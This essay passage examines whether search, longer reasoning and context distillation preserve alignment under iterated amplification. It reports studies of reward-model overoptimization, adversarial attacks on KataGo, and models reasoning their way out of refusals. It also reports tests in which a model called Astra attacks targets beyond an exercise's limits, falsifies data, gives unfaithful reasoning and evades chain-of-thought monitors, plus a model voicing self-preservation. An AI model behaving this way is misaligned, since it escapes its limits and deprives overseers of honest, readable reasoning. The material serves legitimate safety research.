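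### When searching makes the choice worse

A search doesn't always improve on the policy it starts from. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022), Danihelka, Guez and colleagues showed that AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't try every available move.

They illustrate the problem with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who picks moves at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. Suppose the player instead examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one. Both are worth 0, so the player does worse than without searching. If the network learns from this choice, the third move becomes even less probable and later searches are less likely to examine it.

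The solution is to choose which moves to examine partly at random. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines the moves with the highest totals. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this is the same as drawing moves according to p without drawing any move twice. The program then adds a term for each examined move's value to that move's total and plays the move with the highest result. Without the value term, the program would be sampling from p. Adding the term can only switch the choice to a move that is at least as good, so the average can't fall. In the example, two draws include the good move about 49% of the time, so the average could rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

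A full-size Go board has at most 362 options per turn, and AlphaZero works well when it can run many simulations. An agent that writes plans in English has far more options than any search could try, so its search always risks leaving out the best one. The guarantee of Danihelka and colleagues also holds only if the search evaluates moves correctly. If the program values a move at 1 when it is worth 0, a more thorough search makes it more likely to find and play that move.

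### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The second model, called a reward model, has usually learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this moves the system away from the original model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies give every answer with the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n it is

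KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 and natural logarithms, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. The first term is there because picking the best of n answers can make any one answer at most n times as likely. The second term is subtracted because only the very best answers get the full increase. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. For n = 16, the median answer (u = 0.5) becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

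The divergence grows slowly. A thousand answers give about 6 nats, and 60,000 answers give only about 10.

Limiting n also offers some protection. If the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a disastrous answer, picking the best of 1,000 raises the chance to at most one in a million, even if the reward model scores disastrous answers highest. But IDA repeats this step. If distillation is perfect and the reward model stays the same, picking the best of 1,000 answers from the distilled model is equivalent to picking the best of a million from the original. A third round makes it the best of a billion, so the limit then offers little protection against the disastrous answer.

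### How the score and the truth come apart

Asking people to judge enough answers to see exactly where this kind of search goes wrong would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They had this gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and scored those answers with the gold model.

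The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

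With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, 1 point above where it started. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 answers. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone, and the user would be just as well off with the model's first answer. Best-of-n would need about 24 million answers to get that far, but reinforcement learning can move a policy a long way without generating that many for each question.

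The gap has at least two causes, one of which is ordinary noise. Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 2 points better than the mean, because the other half of its lead is random error. This makes the gains smaller than expected, but more search still helps.

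Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A search for the highest score will then find very long answers.

Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more data. The researchers also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh judgments k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k, assuming the curve keeps the same shape each time. They did not test that assumption. The calculation is encouraging for IDA, in which a stronger overseer could supply new judgments every round, but retraining would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

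Later work suggests that collecting more judgments has sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. They found that the highest gold score anyone could reach by search grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain is at most

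σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ is the spread of true quality and p is now the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. In this simplified model, nothing is known about any other answer, so the best a search can do is to find the best of those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

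If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only doubles it. The formula also implies that developers should increase search only in proportion to log M, since searching more risks selecting for the reward model's mistakes. The formula fit very well, with an R² of at least 0.97 whenever the comparisons had no added noise, though for the smallest reward models log M fit almost as well as √(log M).

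Neither experiment involved human judges. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a person's judgment can also differ from what that person really wants, a further gap that their setup couldn't capture. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Why Go hides the problem

Christiano wrote that tree search towards a simple real-world goal "wouldn't preserve alignment", but he didn't argue for this. When a reader asked how he knew, the reply in the comments was that tree search maximises whatever function it is given, and a strong enough search for the maximum of an imperfect function doesn't preserve alignment.

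Suppose a company with a helpful assistant wants fewer complaints about its deliveries. On its own, the assistant would suggest better packaging or more drivers. The company adds a tree search that simulates thousands of plans and picks the one with the fewest predicted complaints. The winning plan is to remove the complaints form from the website. The assistant would almost never have proposed this, but it only has to come up once for the search to pick it. The assistant's good intentions affect which plans the search tries first, but not which one it picks.

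In Go, the same search causes no such trouble because winning is what the developers want. The program plays until the game ends and counts the points by the rules, so no one has to estimate whether the result is good. If v rates a bad position too highly, the search will steer towards it, the program will lose games from there, and training will lower v. Even a game of random moves has a winner, which one commenter on Christiano's essay thought keeps p from "departing reality entirely". Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense better grounded than iterated amplification in general. A question-answering system that consults copies of itself gets no signal comparable to the result of a game.

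The rules of Go also give the search a perfect simulator. A company's model of its customers is only an estimate, and a plan can get the highest score because the model wrongly predicts how customers will respond to it.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, the exact score is known only at the end of the game. During the search, the program relies on v, a learned estimate that has weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for these weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use that copy's network to predict KataGo's moves.

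The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. After the researchers fixed this with a simple rule about passing, a second adversary learned a better strategy, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before the capture. The second adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the compute used for KataGo.

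Giving KataGo more search helped, but not by much. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with later ones from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research institute FAR.AI summarizes its later work. A "visit" is one step of the search.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
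|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after training on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further training (new adversary) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
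| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. This is probably because a search mostly averages the network's own estimates. If the network misjudges every position in which the ring is in danger, searching more of them doesn't help until the search happens to reach a position after the capture.

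A human can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries succeeded with variants. The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against but lost to new ones. One of these won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096, so search is a good defence against some attacks. Lastly, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type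 of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame, but it was also vulnerable.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer noted that several of these attacks are still ring attacks, and that the number of different ring positions is enormous. A human beginner can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation, but KataGo seems to learn each variety separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. The loop can therefore settle on a policy that plays at a superhuman level in the games it practises but worse than a beginner in others.

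KataGo was still trying to win these games, so they show a lack of competence rather than misalignment. They are more worrying for what they suggest about agents that search for the plan with the highest score from a reward model. Wang and colleagues had to train an adversary to find positions that KataGo's network rated wrongly. Such an agent's own search can find the reward model's errors, because it selects a bad plan whenever the model mistakenly scores that plan above the good ones.

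### Tasks with an exact checker

Search is much safer when a program can check the result exactly. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. In a language such as Lean, mathematicians write a proof so precisely that a small program can check each step against fixed rules. The check is just as reliable when the proof is strange or came after many failed attempts.

Over many attempts, an exact checker is much more reliable than a learned judge. Suppose a learned judge wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million and its errors are independent. If a search produces a million bad proofs, there is a 63% chance that the judge will accept at least one. An exact checker rejects them all unless it has a bug. The agent can safely learn from every proof the checker accepts, much as AlphaGo Zero learns from finished games.

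A beginning agent gets less useful feedback from attempting proofs than from playing Go, though. Every game of Go has a winner, but random steps almost never prove an interesting theorem, so the agent needs easier theorems to start with. Its progress depends partly on whether each new theorem is close enough to the ones it can already prove.

The checker also doesn't verify that a theorem matches what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept the proof. For sorting, it's easy to add the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, but nobody knows how to write a complete requirement for a good public transit system.

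## Letting the agent think longer

A planner can spend another week thinking about a transit system without first writing down a formula for a good one. This makes longer thought an attractive alternative to search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano hoped that a policy that in some sense already "wants" to be aligned might become smarter and more aligned by thinking longer.

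People often work this way. Someone who hurriedly writes a blunt email to a colleague may reread it ten minutes later and soften it. The extra time helps because the writer cares about the colleague's feelings. A writer who wanted to hurt the colleague could use the same ten minutes to find a crueller phrase.

### One long line of thought

An agent that thinks longer keeps updating a single set of notes, its workspace. If w₀ holds the question, A reads it and writes some notes, then reads those notes and writes a better set, and so on:

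w₁ = A(w₀), w₂ = A(w₁), …, w_T = A(w_{T−1})

After T steps, the agent reads its answer off the notes.

Decomposition can use just as much compute, but it gives each copy of A a different part of the task. In a crossword, a single solver solves the clues one after another, and each answer supplies letters for the clues that cross it. If forty copies take one clue each, they finish in the time it takes to solve one clue, but none of them has letters from crossing answers. The single solver takes longer. A line of thought with 10,000 steps of one second each takes almost three hours, and more computers won't shorten it, because each step needs the result of the one before.

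When a single agent does all the work, it sees the whole job and can refuse it, so there is less worry that it will do harm unknowingly, as the clerks do when they calculate a missile's path. But the agent also reads every harmful input in full, so it loses the protection that small, separate questions might give.

Whether more steps help depends on how well the agent catches its own mistakes. Suppose its first reaction to a request is misguided 30% of the time. At each further step, a sound line of thought has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a misguided one has a 10% chance of recovering. After enough steps, the agent is misguided about 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the time, down from 30%. If its chance of recovering is only 1% per step, the figure rises to 50%, and the agent would have done better to answer at once. Christiano's condition that the policy start out close to aligned amounts to assuming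 that it will catch mistakes much more readily than it makes them.

### One cycle of STaR

If a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, each step becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses chains of thought in a training loop that closely resembles IDA.

The researchers start with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and thousands of questions that come with answers but no worked solutions. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the right choice is a grocery cart. They show the model ten worked examples, and it then writes its own reasoning and answer for every question. The researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is right. If it is wrong, they tell the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They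 then delete this hint, so that the text looks as if the model had worked out the answer unaided. They train the original model on all the reasoning they kept and use the resulting model to start the next round.

Thinking before answering is the amplification step here, and the training is the distillation step. But the new model learns to reproduce the reasoning along with the answer, so it gets better at slow thinking instead of learning to reach the same answers quickly.

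The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J on multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA) and on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On the everyday questions, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained to answer directly.

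The gain depends on the answer key, which determines which of the model's own reasoning the training reinforces. Nobody checks the reasoning itself, which is a problem when a right answer is easy to reach by luck. Suppose a model understands 30% of a set of five-choice questions and guesses the rest, getting another 14% right. About a third of the reasoning that training reinforces is then worthless. With yes-or-no questions, the share is more than half. If the model gets ten tries at each five-choice question and the researchers keep one right answer for each, lucky guesses make up about two-thirds of what it learns from.

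Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem. When they made the model's attempts more varied, it reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and its notes for addition problems turned into nonsense. Even with their standard method, some of the reasoning that passed was circular. The model would say that the answer must have a certain property and that one option had it, then choose that option without explaining why.

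Researchers still use STaR for comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) treats it as the main example of training that puts accuracy first, and notes that such training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is a problem for IDA, because an overseer who can't check every answer would want to know which ones the agent is unsure of.

### Training on long reasoning today

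STaR's successors apply the same idea to much longer chains of thought. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as sampling and verification, and proposes a similar loop for teaching models general reasoning strategies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that made it confident it could scale up such training.

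OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning. A model writes a long chain of thought and then an answer, and training makes it more likely to reason in ways that led to highly rewarded answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as effectively a search for the chains of thought most useful for getting a high reward. In practice, this blurs Christiano's contrast between thinking longer and searching. Even if the model does no explicit search when it answers, training found its ways of reasoning through a search, and if the reward is imperfect, they may include ways of exploiting it.

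The San Francisco company Deep Cogito names IDA as its method. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built from the open models Llama and Qwen. To amplify a model, Deep Cogito has it use more compute on a question, with techniques that a footnote compares to chains of thought, answer checking and sampling several responses. The company then trains the model to internalise the result.

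Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) emphasizes the second step more. The goal is for the model to guess where its reasoning would end up without carrying it out, which is much closer to Christiano's idea of distillation than STaR is. For its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the company also gave a training signal for the thinking itself, whereas most developers use only the final output. It reports that this model matched DeepSeek R1 0528, another open reasoning model, with chains of thought 60% shorter. It also says its first eight models cost less than $3.5 million in total. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE described the company as grading the individual steps of a model's reasoning, which the company claims makes unnecessary and mistaken steps less likely.

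Deep Cogito's self-reported figures suggest that a model can absorb some of its long reasoning, but they don't show how many rounds of this would keep helping. The company calls IDA an alignment strategy, but the benchmarks in both announcements measure only capability.

### When nobody has the answer key

Deep Cogito uses its method in all domains, including those where answers are hard to verify, but doesn't explain in either announcement what replaces the answer key there.

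Zelikman and colleagues suggested a vote as a possible substitute. The model would sample many chains of thought and treat the most common answer as correct, so that STaR could run on questions alone. Training on that answer reinforces whatever answer the model already tends to give, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model's attempts at a yes-or-no question are independent. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 attempts is right 79% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 21% of the time.

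People could instead judge the reasoning. In a small test by Zelikman and colleagues, 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations of the model's correct answers. They were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to ones that people had written. The researchers thought this showed how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, and didn't take it as a sign of human-level reasoning. The result also suggests a danger for IDA, since a model that learns from such rankings could learn to write convincing explanations rather than correct ones.

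Without a checker or a good judge, thinking longer can still help an agent use what it already knows, as it did with the cook's sugar and salt. The agent may also notice that two of its beliefs conflict, but if it resolves the conflict by giving up the true one, no outside check would catch the mistake.

### Does more thought make an agent more aligned?

There is some reason to expect that thinking longer makes an agent safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), released with the company's most capable model, claims that reasoning helps models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. A model that compares a request with the rules before answering has a chance to notice a trick. Astra is also better than earlier models at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, with the defence's success rate in tests rising from 96.23% to 99.79%.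 But OpenAI attributes this progress to training against an automated attacker, so it isn't evidence that thinking longer makes a model safer.

Experiments on reasoning itself are less encouraging. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues constructed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Anthropic's Claude models were especially easily distracted by irrelevant information. OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction better but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. When it reasoned for longer, Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed a stronger inclination towards self-preservation, which it described as a wish to keep assisting users.

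Gema and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may bring out preferences that short answers don't reveal. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 was already less aligned than it seemed, and Christiano's condition was not met in the first place. Whether longer reasoning reveals misalignment or causes it, amplification produces behaviour that a developer who checked only quick answers hasn't tested. The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers designed the tasks to make longer reasoning go wrong, and the model stated an inclination rather than acting on it.

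Training a model to reason can also weaken safeguards it already has. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models trained to reason on harmless material sometimes reasoned their way out of refusing harmful requests, even though nobody had written the requests to trick them. For example, a model might identify a request for help opening a stranger's safe as harmful, then reason that the user is probably a locksmith. Yong and Bach attributed this to the training, which had made the models more compliant in general, and to the models' reasoning, which could lower their estimate of how harmful a request was.

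This is close to a direct counterexample to the claim that longer thought preserves alignment. The models began with a working safeguard, which became less reliable after training that contained nothing harmful. But a small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely fixed this without reducing their reasoning ability. A developer who runs many rounds of IDA would presumably have to find and fix each such side effect before the next round built on it.

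Even an agent that thinks about the right question may ignore its own conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. AISI looked closely at a subset of runs where such behaviour was more likely, and found that Astra considered the limits of the exercise in every one but still often went beyond them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected its actions.

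Such suspicions become more common when Astra thinks for longer. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Some of this increase may reflect more chances to mention a suspicion rather than greater awareness. But the suspicions make good behaviour harder to interpret. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

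### Reading the agent's reasoning

A person or another model can read an agent's chain of thought, which gives longer thought a safety advantage that doesn't depend on the agent's good intentions. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or part of a word it writes. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one reason chains of thought are so informative. The other is that models have struggled to keep information out of them, even when told to.

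*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends further research into monitoring chains of thought, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour. One of its many authors, Buck Shlegeris, worked with Christiano on the 2018 decomposition experiments.

At the end of 2025, the evidence favoured letting agents think longer. OpenAI used 24 test environments to measure how well one model could work out what another had done and why. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reading their reasoning worked much better than looking only at their actions and answers. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that answers quickly, and easier to monitor, though it takes more compute to run. This was a good argument for amplifying an agent with more thinking rather than a larger model. Two large reinforcement-learning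 runs hadn't noticeably made models harder to monitor, although OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might.

Less than nine months later, Astra turned out to be harder to monitor than Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning, when the model has instructions to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |
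| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In the first test, a user might ask the model to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning. Another instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. The last row comes from AISI, which warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the figure too high.

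Most of the decline in ordinary use comes simply from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which leave out evidence that a monitor needs. The gap to Sol narrows when Astra's reasoning is longer, but it remains in a few tests. In one, a patient's opinion changes Astra's medical answers, but it gives a justification in its reasoning that looks independent of that opinion. STaR's hints produced training text with the same flaw, an explanation that omits what led to the answer.

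OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers merely told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

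When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard maths problems during a programming job, a monitor with access to everything always noticed. OpenAI concluded that the danger may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, disputes this. A model that knows its reasoning is being read could still write out the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan and leave out the rest.

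OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and judges Astra better aligned overall than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. The commentary points out that OpenAI's case for Astra's alignment rests partly on reading its reasoning, so a fall in monitorability also weakens that part of the case.

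OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly train Astra to write reasoning that looks good, and quite confident that changes to the network's design aren't responsible. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The commentary's author doubts that greater general capability explains everything, because they would have expected 5 to 9 minutes in the last row of the table.

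The connection between skill without written reasoning and poor monitorability is awkward for IDA, whatever produced it in Astra. Distilling long thought is meant to let the agent reach the same conclusions without writing out the reasoning. Deep Cogito presents its shorter chains of thought as an achievement, and they do save money for users who pay by the word. But each successful round also turns some reasoning that an overseer could read into intuition that nobody can read. The next round of long thought may again be readable, but it builds on that intuition.

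Developers can also let an agent think longer without having it write its thoughts down. A looped transformer, which OpenAI used to some extent in Astra, runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. If the technique spreads, thinking longer could make agents more capable without giving overseers any written reasoning to read.

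### What longer thought cannot supply

In principle, thinking longer can amplify an agent at least as much as decomposition can, because Rosa with unlimited time could do anything her tree of copies can.

Existing models run out of useful thoughts much sooner. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning showed no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning reliably helped only when the researchers also rewarded the reasoning process, and even then the best accuracy, 77.1%, came with chains of just 35 to 40 tokens, or about two sentences. An agent can also get stuck in a loop. If it always responds to the same notes in the same way and writes a set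 of notes for the second time, it will repeat everything that followed, no matter how much time it has left.

Distillation can give the agent a better starting point for its next attempt, but only if the agent solves something new. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR couldn't get started with GPT-2, a smaller model, even on addition problems. Without hints, GPT-J usually had to master sums of one length before it made progress on sums with one more digit. Hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32% in a single round. But they barely helped with the maths word problems, where they yielded usable reasoning for only about 37 more of the 7,473 training questions (0.5%). The model never produced any reasoning worth keeping for more than 70% of the set. The final number in a word problem presumably gives too little information about the steps that lead to it.

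An agent that thinks alone also has to check its conclusions with the same judgment that produced them. If it has misunderstood what its user wants, it may build a careful and consistent plan on the misunderstanding, and more time will mostly make the plan more detailed. It can't deduce facts that it has no evidence about, either. An assistant that doesn't know whether its client prefers to meet on Tuesday or Thursday has to ask the client or look at the calendar, no matter how long it thinks.

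## Giving the agent information, tools and written principles

Showing the assistant its client's calendar settles the choice of day at once. This kind of amplification changes what the agent has to hand. If x is the task and c is the added material, then

A⁺(x) = A(c, x)

where c can be a document, an instruction, a tool's output or a criticism of the agent's first attempt. A single copy of the agent does the work, and the extra compute goes mostly on obtaining and reading c. Distillation then trains A to answer x as if it had seen c.

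### Learning a returns policy by heart

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle she has opened. Most shops allow 30 days, so the model gives "30 days" a probability of 70%, "14 days" 10% and all other answers 20%. This shop's policy, c, allows only 14 days for opened electrical goods. The amplification half consists of giving the model this policy, which changes the probabilities to 95% for "14 days", 3% for "30 days" and 2% for other answers.

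The shop could show the model the policy before every question, but the model would then have to read six pages each time. So a developer collects a few thousand questions that customers might ask and has the model answer them with the policy in view. The developer then trains a copy that can't see the policy to give the same answers. Training lowers the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which for the kettle starts at

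0.95 log(0.95/0.10) + 0.03 log(0.03/0.70) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.20) ≈ 2.0 nats

and reaches zero when the copy is 95% sure of "14 days" without seeing the policy.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this method as context distillation. Their c was a 4,600-word text of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They trained the new model, p_θ, to minimise

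L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where p₀ is the original model, C is the text and X is drawn from a large collection of other writing.

Training the model on the document itself, which might seem simpler, has a different effect from having the model read it in its prompt. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, but a model trained on that list learns that such lists are common and won't expect 64 until it sees some counting. Similarly, a model trained on the text of the returns policy might get better at writing returns policies but still tell the customer 30 days.

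Askell and colleagues found that the distilled model did about as well as one with the conversations in its prompt on many, but not all, of their tests. Contractors who talked to both found the distilled model slightly worse. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet models prompted with them often avoided harmful behaviour. The conversations seem to have brought out a concept of a good assistant that the models already had.

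### What survives distillation

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) measured how much performance is lost in distillation on ten language tasks in *Learning by Distilling Context*. A model that could read the instructions scored 43.4 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the reference answers. Without the instructions it scored 9.0, and distillation raised this to 34.7. The student kept about three-quarters of the gain while reading 11 times less text. A student can usually do no better than its teacher, but it can learn from several teachers that each read different material. It can therefore learn from more material than any one teacher could read at once.

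The student may also learn to rely on the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues taught a model to perform a particular task whenever it saw that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and taught it again. In one version, each task came with its own kind of text, so the model could ignore the number and go by the text. It scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text, the scores were 70% and 16%, so the model was now using the number. A developer who tested only with the right number would have thought the two versions about equally successful.

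A later paper, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), trains the student on its own answers. The student writes an answer without c, and a teacher that has c assigns a probability to each word. The method also reverses the KL divergence, so the largest penalties fall on answers to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. In the kettle example, most of the penalty would come from the 70% probability that the student gives to "30 days".

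| Task | Accuracy without c | With c in view | After older context distillation | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Frozen Lake, a small grid game | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| Medical questions (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Safety classification (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The students outperformed the models that could still read c. For the first two tasks, Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students were trained on, so those results aren't evidence that distillation can extract more from c than it contains.

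In the maths problems and the game, the model wrote c itself, as a list of lessons from its attempts. The list helped much more in the game, where the researchers had withheld some of the rules and each attempt revealed something about them. In maths, the model had no answer key and could only reflect on what it had written. This fits the idea that c helps most when it adds information from outside the model, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different models with very different starting scores.

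More material can also make an agent worse. When the maths model read its raw past attempts instead of the lessons, its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. Lessons written by a larger model could lower the scores of smaller models that read them, although they improved when they learned the same lessons through distillation.

### Tools

A tool produces a different c for each task. A calculator returns a sum, a search engine returns pages and a calendar returns next week's appointments, so the amplified agent is A(T(x), x), where T is the tool. (In practice the agent usually also has to decide what to ask the tool.)

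Distilling a tool makes sense only if its answers stay true. Snell and colleagues took a model that had learned to add eight-digit numbers step by step and trained it to give the answer directly. A developer could try to replace a calculator in the same way, with some loss of accuracy. But a model that has memorised a calendar will be wrong as soon as the client moves a meeting. In that case the agent should learn to check the calendar instead of memorising it, and the gain lasts only as long as the agent has the tool.

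Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, treats context distillation and "sleep-time compute" as ways of doing work in advance. In sleep-time compute, a model thinks about a document before anyone has asked a question. Working in advance saves the most computation when many questions concern the same document and are easy to predict, as with questions about a returns policy. A scientist's next question may meet neither condition.

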